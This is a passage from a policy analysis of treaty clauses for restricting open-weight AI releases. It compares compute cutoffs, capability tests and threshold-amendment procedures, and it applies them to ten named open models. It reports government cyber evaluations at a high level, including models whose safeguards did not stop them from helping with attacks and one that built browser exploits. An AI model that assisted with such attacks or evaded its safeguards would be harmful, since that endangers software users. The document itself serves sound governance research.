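If the developers of all nine dangerous models above the cutoff take the test up to three times, about 4.4 models pass instead of 1.8. Retesting matters most under a rebuttable presumption, where the developer decides when to present evidence. The treaty should require earlier results to stay on the record and allow a new test only if the developer has changed the model or shown a fault in the previous test.

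Real tests may also have a different balance of errors. Scholefield and colleagues cite researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model that does badly on a dangerous-capability test is probably safe, but one that does well is not necessarily dangerous. If so, the tests would have higher sensitivity and lower specificity. At 95% sensitivity and 60% specificity, requiring both triggers would block 8.6 dangerous models and 16 safe ones. Requiring only one would block 100 of the safe models, more than half. A clause that blocks release on either trigger therefore needs a test with few false alarms.

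### When the errors overlap

The test would probably not be equally accurate for large and small models. Large models tend to know more biology, so a written biology test may wrongly flag mostly large models. A test developed on large models may also miss a small model with an unusual specialism.

Suppose the test still flags 8 dangerous models and 19 safe ones overall, but they are divided differently above and below the cutoff. It flags an average of 7.8 of the 9 dangerous models above the cutoff and has only a 20% chance of flagging the one below. It also flags 12 of the 40 safe models above the cutoff and 7 of the 150 below.

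| Rule | Dangerous blocked, equal accuracy | Dangerous blocked, overlapping errors | Safe blocked, equal accuracy | Safe blocked, overlapping errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both required | 7.2 | 7.8 | 4 | 12 |
| Either is enough | 9.8 | 9.2 | 55 | 47 |

Combining the cutoff with the test helps less when their errors overlap. A rule that blocks a model only if both measures flag it blocks three times as many safe models as it would without the overlap, because the test wrongly flags many of the same models as the cutoff. A rule that blocks a model if either measure flags it catches only 0.2 additional dangerous models compared with the cutoff alone, instead of 0.8.

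A treaty body could estimate the overlap by testing a random sample of models below the cutoff each year. Without this sample, it would have plenty of data on large models but could only guess about small ones.

### Dangerous models below the cutoff

If nine of ten dangerous models exceed the compute cutoff and testers examine only those above it, even a perfect test will miss the tenth. The gap between requiring both triggers and accepting either one also widens if developers learn to get the same abilities from less compute. If only five of the ten exceed the cutoff and the test catches 80% of dangerous models, requiring both triggers blocks four on average, while accepting either blocks nine.

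*Rolling Thresholds for AGI Scaling Regulation*, an online proposal, has the same gap. It would delay the next size of training run until researchers have studied current models and built tests based on them. The proposal acknowledges that it does not address models that use far less compute than frontier models, and says that variants covering them would need "a lot more regulatory capabilities".

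The simplest remedy is to lower the compute cutoff for testing while leaving the cutoff for any outright ban unchanged. The developer of a harmless model above the lower cutoff would then face a test and some delay, which is a much smaller burden than a ban. But the number of models that need testing rises quickly as the cutoff falls, and models below the new cutoff would still go untested.

Testers could also run a cheap screening test on every model below the cutoff, then an intensive test on those it flags. If the screening test is as accurate as the intensive test in the example, and the two tests' errors are unrelated, testers would run about 65 intensive tests instead of 49. They would block 7.8 dangerous models instead of 7.2, and 5.5 safe ones instead of 4.

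Screening every model before intensive testing looks cheap for 200 models, but not for the 200,000 on Hugging Face. At $100 each, the screens alone would cost $20 million. If they wrongly flagged 10% of the models, the 20,000 intensive tests that followed would cost $20 billion. A false-alarm rate of 0.1% would lead to 200 tests, costing $200 million. Universal screening is therefore only practical if the screen almost never flags a harmless model, and a screen that met this standard would probably miss more of the dangerous ones.

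Regulators could also choose which models to test according to who developed them. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that laws on frontier AI should cover large AI developers instead of particular models or uses. A release clause based on this idea could require tests of every model that a large developer wants to publish, including small ones. This would cover a likely source of small but capable models, because large developers own the big models whose outputs can be used to train them. It would miss a little-known firm that trained a specialised biology model on good laboratory data.

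The power to designate individual models, as in the EU, could cover some of those firms. For open weights the testers need to hear about the model before publication, so the power should come with a notice period. A draft could define which models need testing as follows:

> The testing requirement applies to a model if (a) its training took more than [cutoff] FLOP; (b) its developer trained it on the outputs of a model above that cutoff; (c) its developer spent more than [amount] on training AI models in the past year; or (d) the testers have evidence that it may have a capability listed in this article. Anyone who intends to publish a model that took more than [lower figure] FLOP to train shall notify the testers thirty days before publishing it. If the testers do not respond within that time, the developer may publish unless (a), (b) or (c) applies.

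Allowing publication if the testers don't respond within thirty days is acceptable because it applies only to models that no one has yet found a reason to test. The lower compute cutoff has to be high enough to keep the number of notices within what the testers can read. A developer below that cutoff could still publish a dangerous model without telling anyone, so the treaty would need a separate ban on knowingly publishing a model with one of the listed capabilities. That ban would deter some developers and let prosecutors charge others after the release.

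## Applying the three triggers to released open models

Ten models that anyone can download, from Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024 to GLM-5.3 in 2026, are enough to show where the clauses give different results. The US companies OpenAI and Meta made three of them, and the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai made the other seven. The selection favours well-known and recent models, so the counts describe only these ten.

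### Compute estimates and verdicts

Most of the estimates come from Epoch AI, which grades each figure as confident, likely or speculative. The figure for Llama 3.1 405B is the one Scher and colleagues use, and it implies about 15.6 trillion training tokens. For DeepSeek's two V4 models, anyone can check the estimates with the usual formula, because the company's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), gives both active parameters and tokens:

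V4-Pro: 6 × (49 × 10^9) × (33 × 10^12) ≈ 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP

V4-Flash: 6 × (13 × 10^9) × (32 × 10^12) ≈ 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | FLOP | 10^23 | 10^24 | 10^25 | 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | About 20 billion | – | 5.5 × 10^23 | Over | Under | Under | Under |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion, 13 billion active | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 | Over | Over | Under | Under |
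| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion, 37 billion active | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | Over | Over | Under | Under |
| DeepSeek-R1 | As V3 | As V3, plus post-training | 4.0 × 10^24 | Over | Over | Under | Under |
| gpt-oss-120b | About 120 billion | – | 4.9 × 10^24 | Over | Over | Under | Under |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion, 49 billion active | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 | Over | Over | Too close | Under |
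| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion, all active | About 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | Over | Over | Over | Under |
| GLM-5.2 | 753 billion, about 40 billion active | No confirmed count | Unknown | Over | Over | Unsettled | Under |
| GLM-5.3 | As GLM-5.2 | No confirmed count | Unknown | Over | Over | Unsettled | Under |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion, 104 billion active | Not on the model card | Unknown | Over | Over | Unsettled | Under |

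Three of the four cutoffs barely distinguish between these models. A limit of 10^23 FLOP bans all ten, and would even ban Meta's Llama 3.2 3B, which has three billion parameters and took 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP to train. A limit of 10^24 permits only gpt-oss-20b, and 10^26 permits all ten. The 10^25 limit, which the Centre for Future Generations chose for its ban on open release, divides them, but outsiders can determine whether it bans a model for only six of the ten.

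DeepSeek-V4-Pro's estimated compute is 3% below 10^25 FLOP, but the formula covers only pre-training. After pre-training, DeepSeek trained separate specialist models for areas such as mathematics and coding, then trained a single model to imitate them. The difference between V3 and R1 in Epoch's table is 7 × 10^23 FLOP. If V4-Pro's later training took as much, its total is about 1.04 × 10^25. Repeated calculations could also put the model over the threshold. DeepSeek describes a system for recalculating selected intermediate results, and repeating about 9% of the computation used to make predictions during training would be enough. A treaty that counted only pre-training would permit the release, while one that counted every operation would probably ban it.

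Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, does not give the number of training tokens, so an outsider cannot tell from the card whether Kimi K3 exceeds the limit of 10^25 FLOP. With 104 billion active parameters, the model reaches that limit at about 16 trillion tokens. Moonshot trained its previous-generation model on 15.5 trillion, according to *Kimi K2* (2025). The same number of tokens would put K3 at 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the limit, and V4-Pro's 33 trillion would put it at 2.1 × 10^25.

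GLM-5.2 is probably under 10^25 FLOP. A blog post, *GLM-5.2 passes the frontier vibe check* (2026), gives its size as 753 billion parameters, with about 40 billion active. The post is weak evidence, but the figures are the right order of magnitude for a model of this kind. At that size, GLM-5.2 would need about 42 trillion training tokens to reach 10^25. Nobody outside Z.ai can be sure without a confirmed token count, and Epoch AI leaves the compute column blank even for the earlier GLM-5. Z.ai says GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training", in an announcement quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026). The two models therefore have the same pre-training total and would be treated the same under a clause that counts only pre-training.

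A published estimate doesn't always show whether a model exceeds the threshold, because it may be partly a guess. Epoch AI put the older GLM-4's training compute at 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP by combining Z.ai's figure of ten trillion tokens with someone else's speculation that the model had 200 billion parameters. With 160 billion parameters, the same calculation gives 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP, which puts the model below the threshold instead of above it.

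### Testing the models for cyber capability

The most useful public evidence for a capability trigger is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI compared GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with earlier closed models.

The first test used 70 short tasks in areas such as finding software flaws, attacking websites and breaking cryptography. Eighteen of the tasks suit a technical person with little security experience, 25 an apprentice, 19 a practitioner and eight an expert with at least ten years in the field. Each model had five attempts per task. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the strongest closed models from four months earlier. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

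The testers also used cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model must carry out a whole attack by itself. One range has 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months earlier. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a seven-month-old model that had not been at the cyber frontier. AISI gives these results less weight because it has fewer ranges than short tasks, and because a stall may come from poor long-range planning rather than weak hacking skill. The ranges also have no active defenders, so finishing one would not show that a model could break into a well-protected company.

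The testers made no special effort to elicit the open models' full ability, such as the malicious fine-tuning OpenAI did on gpt-oss, and they think they slightly underestimated that ability. When V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, they asked again.

Suppose a treaty blocks any open model that does as well as GPT-5.3-Codex on the 70 tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (February 2026) says the company treated that model as High in cyber capability as a precaution, so at least one developer has taken this level of capability seriously. GLM-5.2 reaches that level and would be blocked, while V4-Pro does not and could be released. If the treaty used the range instead, GLM-5.2 could probably be released too.

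Kimi K3's weights came out too late for the study, but the British institute later tested the model with the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Decoder reports that they found it better than GLM-5.2 at offensive cyber tasks but far behind the leading American models, and that its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks. CAISI had judged GLM-5.2 to be probably the most capable open model in cyber when Z.ai released it. If Kimi K3's lead over GLM-5.2 carries over to the 70 tasks, it is probably above the threshold too.

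For GLM-5.3, the developer's own results look more alarming than the independent ones. Z.ai reported 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, which beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier in October 2026. Counting back from the August announcement, that is about when GPT-5.3-Codex appeared, so GLM-5.3 is around the line. The most worrying result comes from an experiment that Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* dates to the end of October. GLM-5.3 took security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users, and turned them into working one-click attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each. Because the experiment involved real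 software, the result is hard to dismiss as a quirk of a benchmark.

The verdicts on the other six models are inferences. In 2025 AISI found that leading open models released between January and September trailed the closed frontier by six to ten months, so none of them should match a closed model newer than about March 2025. That puts R1 and both gpt-oss models well below the line. Llama 3.1 405B and V3 are older, so they should fall below it too. The verdict on V4-Flash is the least certain, because DeepSeek reports that it equals V4-Pro on several tests of autonomous work but trails it on the most difficult ones.

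These verdicts do not cover biology. The testers warn that cyber results are not a reliable guide to a model's other abilities, so a treaty with a biology threshold would need a study like the one OpenAI did on gpt-oss for every model near that threshold.

### Where the clauses disagree

The next table takes the inferences at face value. "Both" and "either" refer to the compute cutoff and the cyber line.

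| Clause | Banned | Permitted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute above 10^24 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Compute above 10^25 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Cyber line alone | 3 | 7 | 0 |
| Both, with 10^24 | 3 | 7 | 0 |
| Both, with 10^25 | 0 | 7 | 3 |
| Either, with 10^25 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The 10^24 cutoff bans all three models that reach the cyber line and six that don't. MIRI would not consider those six bans mistakes, because it chose 10^24 to prevent superintelligence, not hacking. In a clause meant to prevent misuse, however, six of the nine bans would be false positives.

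A cutoff of 10^25 gives worse results. The only model it would certainly ban is Llama 3.1 405B, the oldest of the ten, which is almost certainly below the cyber line. GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 probably fall below the cutoff, and K3 may too if Moonshot trained it on as many tokens as K2. If all three do, the cutoff would permit every model the testers would want to stop and ban one that is harmless by the cyber standard. But the Centre for Future Generations proposed the figure for a summit in May 2024, when none of the three existed.

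Models trained with similar amounts of compute can also differ widely in general ability. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Meta's Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek-V3.2 took almost the same compute, 4.1 and 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP, but scored 130.6 and 146.5. The May 2025 version of R1 scored nine points more than V3's base model with about a fifth more compute, and no cutoff in the table falls between their compute totals. The open model Kimi K2.5, trained with 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, scored 148.2, about the same as xAI's closed Grok 4, for which Epoch gives a speculative compute estimate of 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

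A hybrid trigger can correct the false alarms only if its compute cutoff is low enough that testers examine the models that should be blocked. With a cutoff of 10^24, they would examine nine models and block three, but with a cutoff of 10^25 they might miss all three. The tests can be cheap to run. At the developers' advertised prices, one full attempt at a cyber range cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, so ten attempts would cost under $500 even with the more expensive model. The larger expenses are building the ranges and fine-tuning models as an attacker might.

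Four verdicts at the 10^25 threshold are unresolved, three because data are missing and one because of a disagreement over what to count. All twelve compute verdicts on the GLM models and Kimi K3 are inferred, but nine have such wide margins that no plausible token count would change them. A treaty could settle the other three by requiring developers to declare their token counts and total operations before release. Capability evidence is harder to get, and six of the ten capability verdicts are based on a model's age or a comparison with related models. Testers could have collected this evidence for GLM-5.3 in the weeks before its open release. Axios reported that Z.ai gave access only to selected security partners in August, and Epoch AI was listing it as an open model by October.

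All three models above the cyber threshold come from Chinese companies. The three American models fall below it, so the clause would not have blocked any of these releases if the United States alone had adopted it.

### What a lag of a few months means for a fixed line

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open model available and looked for the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. The average gap in score was 8 points (90% interval 7 to 11). The lag grew to six months if the open model had to have the higher score. In October 2025 Epoch AI had estimated a lag of three months.

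DeepSeek estimates from reasoning tests that V4-Pro is three to six months behind closed models. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a different index and found that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier.

| Measure | Open model | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, yaroslavvb | GLM-5.2 | 3.4 |
| General ability, Epoch AI | Best available each day | 4, or 6 by the stricter rule |
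| Reasoning, *DeepSeek-V4* | V4-Pro | 3–6 |
| Short cyber tasks, AISI | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| Short cyber tasks, AISI | V4-Pro | 5 |
| Cyber range, AISI | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 |
| Cyber index, Barry | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 |

The true lag in general ability may be longer. Epoch notes that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, and that closed laboratories sometimes withhold their best models.

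The four-month lag also differs from the time between the first closed model and the first open model to reach a given level. GPT-5 reached an ECI score of 150 in August 2025, and the open model Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, more than eight months later. By November, Gemini 3 Pro had already raised the closed frontier to 153.5. Epoch's method gives a shorter lag because it counts from the last date on which the closed frontier was still within the open model's reach. For a treaty line at 150, the relevant lag is the eight months. Whether K2.6 crossed that line would still be open to dispute, because its score has an interval from 148.4 to 159.3.

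Open models reached the cyber line about four months after closed models did. OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, and by June anyone could download a model that did about as well on the 70 tasks. MIRI expects its agreement to take one to two years to come into force, so governments that began negotiating when the first closed model crossed the line would probably not have had a treaty in force before an open model crossed it too. The parties therefore have to agree on the line before any model reaches it. Once a treaty is in force, the lag is useful because testers can use results from closed models to see what open models will probably be able to do next, and have a few months to prepare.

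The lag between closed and open models is hard to predict for any particular jump in capability. Two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made unusually large gains in cyber capability in April 2026. With a lag of four to seven months, comparable open models would have appeared between August and November, but AISI declined to assume that open developers would repeat those gains, and Kimi K3 did not repeat them. In November the testing company Vals found a narrower gap on two simulated company networks, according to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, a Romanian news report based on a WIRED article. An open DeepSeek model completed 73% of the objectives, compared with about 81% for a restricted OpenAI model. In the harder network, the DeepSeek model completed 21 of 31 objectives and the OpenAI model completed 27. Each attempt with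 DeepSeek cost two or three dollars.

If a fixed threshold works, open models would trail closed ones by more than a few months. Lawful open models would stay just below the threshold while closed models kept improving, so two years after the first closed model crossed it, open models would be about two years behind in the ability it restricts. Each year this would hamper researchers and small firms that depend on open weights more, and the parties would face growing pressure to move the threshold.

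## Who may change the threshold, and by what vote

A threshold that suits one year's models may be wrong two years later, so a treaty needs a rule for changing it. The rule matters even more if the drafters leave the threshold open, because whoever sets it later decides in effect what the treaty bans. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements and lists thresholds for only four. The other four concentrate on verification and leave the threshold open.

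### The 2023 treaty: a yearly review without a vote

Article III of *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* requires the parties to meet at least once a year to review the Moratorium Threshold of 10^24 FLOP. It describes this threshold and the lower Danger Threshold as imperfect proxies that "will be updated over time", because dangerous systems will need less compute as algorithms and prompting improve. Under Article X, the yearly conference also discusses possible changes to both thresholds.

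Only the international agency in Article VI(3) has an express power to adjust the thresholds. The parties promise only to negotiate in good faith to create that agency. The treaty has no voting rule for the conference or the agency, and no article on amendments. If the conference wanted 10^23 and the agency wanted 10^24, nothing in the text would settle which prevails. Article XII leaves disputes about interpretation for the governments to negotiate.

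On the most natural reading, the conference debates changes to the threshold and the agency decides whether to make them. Until the agency exists, the parties would have to rely on general treaty law, under which an amendment normally binds only the states that accept it. A lower national limit under Article XI would not bind developers in other countries. The treaty takes effect sixty days after the second ratification, so it could easily start with two members, no agency and a threshold that nobody has clear authority to change.

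*Taking control* (Miotti, 2025), written for Britain's 2023 AI summit, proposes a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) that would set the initial cutoff and update it later. Miotti recommends starting at 10^24 FLOP. Governments would meet at least once a year to discuss changes, again without a voting rule.

MAGIC would also be the only organisation allowed to train models above the cutoff, so it would be exempt from the limit it sets for everyone else. The agency in the treaty has a similar conflict of interest. It may lift the Moratorium Threshold once it has compelling evidence that human-level AI and superintelligence can be built safely, but it also appears to be the organisation that would build them. People who have spent a decade on a project are poor judges of whether it is safe to finish, so a separate body should make that decision.

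Miotti also reverses the effects of a low and a high threshold. He warns that a threshold set too low could let someone develop human-level AI outside MAGIC, and that one set too high would delay safe development. In fact, a high threshold leaves room for dangerous development. Readers can easily spot this mistake in a policy paper, but if the same wording were in an agency's legal mandate, officials who followed it would raise the threshold when they were worried about dangerous development.

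### The emergency power in MIRI's drafts

Under Article III of the agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues, the Director-General of the technical body may change FLOP thresholds immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. The change expires after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it. The Council, whose only initial members are the United States and China, decides by consensus, so either country can block the extension.

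The procedure for ordinary changes is less clear, because Article III lets the technical body *propose* changes to technical definitions, while Article IV lets it *modify* the training thresholds. If it can only propose, a change needs the consent of both governments and fails if either doesn't respond. If it can modify, the change stands unless one of them vetoes it. MIRI's May 2026 summary supports the second reading, since it describes the technical body as updating FLOP thresholds as needed. But under that reading, a routine change would stand if the Council did nothing and an emergency change would not, which is the wrong way round.

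The evidence for changing the threshold comes from the Article XIII tests of models from declared training runs. The technical body's staff would also watch for new prompting methods that make old models more capable. Most governments might receive only a summary of the results, but the United States and China would get more, because Article X forbids the technical body to withhold information from them. Article XIII does not cover open models that predate the agreement, because they did not come from declared runs, although the testers could download their weights.

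All parties may attend a review conference every three years, but it can only assess how the agreement is working. The drafters concede that three years may be too long for a field that changes this quickly.

An earlier draft, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same thirty-day emergency power but a different Council. That Council has fifteen members, made up of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten others elected for two-year terms, and none of them has a veto. If the members can't reach consensus within 24 hours, a majority of those present and voting decides whether to keep the change. The quorum is ten, so six votes can be enough.

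Six votes can also be enough to raise the cutoff, since the draft has no stricter rule for increases. Exempting a single project, such as a medical model, takes a two-thirds vote. It would therefore be easier to raise the cutoff for everyone than to exempt one project. This is probably an oversight, and requiring a two-thirds vote for increases would fix it.

Scher and colleagues defend the smaller Council by arguing that an agreement is more flexible when fewer governments have to approve changes. This is true as long as those governments agree with one another.

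### What happens on day 31

Suppose researchers find a training method that needs a tenth of the usual compute. The Director-General responds by dividing two of the thresholds in MIRI's agreement by ten, and one Council member objects.

| Day | Event | Training ban starts at | Monitoring starts at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Officials learn of the new method | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP |
| 1 | The Director-General uses the emergency power | 10^23 | 10^21 |
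| 20 | One Council member objects | 10^23 | 10^21 |
| 31 | The change lapses without approval | 10^24 | 10^22 |

Each Council member can veto the technical body's decisions, and the article makes no exception for emergency changes, so the old thresholds might even come back into force on day 20.

Once the old cutoffs return, a run of 10^24 FLOP with the new method does what used to take 10^25 FLOP. The government that wanted the lower cutoff could still have its inspectors refuse individual runs above 10^22 FLOP, including runs in the country that objected. Runs above that size may also use only methods on an approved list. There is no such check below 10^22 FLOP, and a run just under that size would produce a model about as capable as one that used to take 10^23 FLOP.

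A release clause would not have inspections as a backup. If negotiators added a ban on publishing models above 10^24 FLOP and let the Director-General lower that cutoff in the same way, a developer with an unpublished model of 5 × 10^23 FLOP could wait until day 31 and then post the weights. If the objecting government changed its mind on day 40, the Council could restore the lower cutoff, but it couldn't retrieve the model.

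Changes to the agreement require consensus, which Scher and colleagues say makes it "resilient to short-term pressures to relax thresholds or weaken provisions." No government can raise the cap to 10^25 alone, but none can lower it alone either. Because an unchanged cap permits more capable models as training becomes more efficient, a government that wants a weaker treaty only has to refuse every update. The agreement's restrictions on research should slow these efficiency gains, but Scher and colleagues expect that some progress may be impossible to stop.

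Majority voting can't solve the problem in a Council of two, because a majority requires both members. But negotiators can choose what happens when the members disagree. For example, they could let a reduction stand until both governments agree to cancel it, so that either government could keep it in place. Adding members under the present rule would make reductions harder to keep, since each new member would get a veto. If every member has an independent 10% chance of objecting, a reduction survives 81% of the time with two members and 59% of the time with five. The MIRI summary suggests that the Council may never grow beyond two members.

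The veto is still defensible, because the United States and China probably wouldn't sign a treaty that let others tighten the limits on their training. The drafters also worry about overzealous officials whose restrictions would inconvenience the public for little benefit. And a powerful country that loses a vote may ignore the result. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) similarly argues that a treaty body could set a limit on clusters of chips without built-in controls, but could not stop a country with its own chip industry from exceeding a limit it disliked. It therefore predicts that governments will renegotiate such thresholds continuously.

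These arguments are much weaker for a release cutoff. Lowering the cutoff would not stop either government from training a model, using it or letting its companies sell access, so a great power would lose far less by being outvoted.

### Procedures that survive an objection

Scher and colleagues suggest that their agreement could borrow from the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article XV*, which has separate procedures for amendments and for technical changes to annexes. An amendment needs a majority of all parties with no party voting against it, followed by ratification by every state that voted in favour. A technical change is easier:

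- The Director-General has 60 days from receiving a proposal to evaluate it.
- The Executive Council has 90 days from receiving it to recommend adoption or rejection.
- The parties then have 90 days to object, and the recommendation stands if nobody does.
- If a party objects, the full Conference decides at its next session.
- An approved change takes effect 180 days after the Director-General notifies the parties, unless the Council recommends or the Conference chooses another period.

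If the Conference cannot reach consensus, it decides by a two-thirds majority of those present and voting. A single objection therefore forces a vote, whereas under MIRI's agreement an objection from one Council member blocks the change. A change approved by the Conference binds every party, without ratification or an opt-out.

The weakness of this procedure is that it is slow. If nobody objects and everyone uses the full time allowed, a change takes about 360 days to come into force. The Canada Treaty Series' *Amendments to the Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling* (2023) gives the dates for a case in which a state did object. In March 2018 attackers in Salisbury, England, used a nerve agent that was not on the Convention's schedules. On 16 October the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of chemicals. The Director-General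 finished his evaluation in 59 days, and the Council recommended the proposal on the last day of its 90. One state then objected. The Conference adopted the change on 27 November 2019, 407 days after the proposal, and the 180-day wait followed.

Russia made its own proposal in November 2018, which also met an objection. After talks with the other three governments, it submitted a modified version, which the Conference adopted alongside theirs. The objections delayed both changes but blocked neither, and the delay gave the rival governments time to negotiate. In November 2019, China Daily quoted the Convention's Director-General as saying that these were the first changes ever made to its annex on chemicals. The Convention had been in force for 22 years, so changes were rare even though it had a procedure for making them.

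The Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, has a comparable procedure. Under Article 2(9), the parties can tighten the limits on chemicals that the treaty already controls. The secretariat circulates a proposed adjustment at least six months before the meeting where the parties will vote on it. If the parties cannot reach consensus, they can adopt it with two thirds of those present and voting, including majorities of both the developing countries that qualify for special terms and the other parties. The adjustment normally takes effect six months after formal notice and binds every party without ratification. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which governments must ratify.

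An AI treaty could make the same distinction, treating a move of the cutoff from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP as an adjustment and a new limit on inference compute as an amendment. The treaty should explicitly assign the number to the faster procedure, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does for its annex on chemicals. Otherwise a government could argue that a tenfold reduction is a political decision rather than a technical change.

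The double majority would also need adapting. The Montreal Protocol's original 1987 text instead required a two-thirds majority that accounted for at least half of the parties' consumption of the controlled chemicals. The AI equivalent might be half of the declared AI chips, but a country that owned more than half of them would have a veto.

| Procedure | Who approves a lasting reduction | Can one state block it? | When it takes effect |
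|---|---|---|---|
| *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* | Unclear | Probably, for itself, until the agency exists | Unspecified |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft | Majority of a fifteen-member Council | No | At once in an emergency |
| Scher and colleagues | Every Council member | Yes, if it sits on the Council | At once in an emergency |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, technical changes | The Council if no party objects, otherwise the Conference | No, but it can force a vote | Normally 180 days after notice |
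| Montreal Protocol, adjustments | Two thirds of the parties, with majorities of both groups | No | Normally six months after notice |

Neither established procedure would be fast enough on its own. If negotiators combined the Chemical Weapons Convention's timetable with MIRI's thirty-day emergency power, an emergency reduction could lapse eleven months before the permanent one took effect. Either the emergency change has to last until the vote, or the vote has to come much sooner.

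### Experts, governments or a formula

A technical body can act within a day and can see evidence that most governments can't, such as a developer's training code and data. Its staff have less claim than governments to decide how much of the world's AI is legal, since nobody elected them and many would have to come from the companies they regulate. Governments could also put pressure on the Director-General, who serves four years and can be reappointed once. Anyone who wants a second term needs the approval of both the United States and China. A single longer term would reduce that pressure.

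A treaty that relied more on government safety institutes, as the Conditional AI Safety Treaty does, would make it easier to hold experts to account in their own countries, but it would need a rule for disagreements between institutes. If the American institute favours 10^24 and the Chinese one 10^23, the treaty could apply the lower figure until they agree. Either institute could then restrict both countries on its own, so this rule would suit the release cutoff better than the training cap.

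A vote of all parties has more legitimacy, but the parties would need to see the evidence for a change, and that evidence may be secret. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires the Director-General to send every party each proposal and the information needed to assess it. The convention's annex now lists the newly added chemicals by name and structure. In an AI treaty, the reason for lowering the threshold may be a training method that the treaty forbids anyone to share. Even without an explanation, laboratories could infer from a tenfold cut that a method ten times more efficient probably exists.

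Scientists from several countries who hold security clearances could inspect the evidence and report only whether it supports the proposed threshold. The parties would then vote on that finding. The Council in MIRI's draft treaty could already do something like this, since it may invite selected parties to closed sessions and show them sensitive information. But the Council chooses whom to invite, so the treaty should give other parties the right to nominate some of the scientists.

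A treaty could avoid most votes on the threshold by using a formula to change it. Heim and Koessler distinguish a fixed threshold that regulators update from a dynamic one that changes by a rule. If the treaty divided the threshold by three every year, 10^24 FLOP would become about 3.3 × 10^23 after one year and 1.1 × 10^23 after two, without a vote or any secret evidence. A government that wanted to stop the decline would have to persuade the others. Lobbyists would have fewer chances to intervene after the negotiations, but they would have strong reasons to fight over the formula during them.

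A formula cannot account for a sudden discovery, and a bad one stays in force until somebody changes it. Heim and Koessler therefore recommend letting regulators adjust even a dynamic threshold as they learn which models are risky. The EU can leave such updates to its Commission, but a treaty between rival powers has no executive that both sides already trust. Combining a formula for gradual change with an emergency power for experts and a later vote by governments would cover more situations than any one of these alone.

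### Parties without a seat on the Council

Scher and colleagues want almost every country to join the treaty, but they give most members very little say in amending it. A party outside the Council can recommend an amendment, which the Council must consider but need not adopt. The Council sends its own proposed amendments to all parties with an explanation, but these take effect as soon as the Council members agree, so two governments could change the obligations of more than a hundred others.

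In France, for example, the company Mistral publishes open models. If the Council lowered a release cutoff, France could argue against the change and might attend the closed session if the Council invited it, but it would have no vote. It could withdraw with twelve months' notice, but in that time it would have to give up its large AI clusters or make them permanently inoperable. It would also remain exposed to sanctions, and possibly military action, if others found credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence. Few parliaments would happily ratify a treaty on those terms. In partial compensation, only Council members pay for the regular budget.

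The earlier draft on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives the parties more say. Every party has one vote in a Conference that elects ten of the fifteen Council members and revises the annexes on the Council's recommendation. A third of the parties can have an amendment considered, and any single party can block one. Parties that want to stop an amendment recommended by the Council must reject it within 90 days. The ten elected members could outvote the five permanent ones on the training cap, a risk that the United States and China are unlikely to accept.

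Negotiators could avoid this choice by using different procedures for training and release. The United States and China could keep their vetoes over the training cap, which restricts what they can build. All parties could vote on the release cutoff, which affects researchers and small companies everywhere, as well as anyone whom a dangerous open model might harm. The release provision could read:

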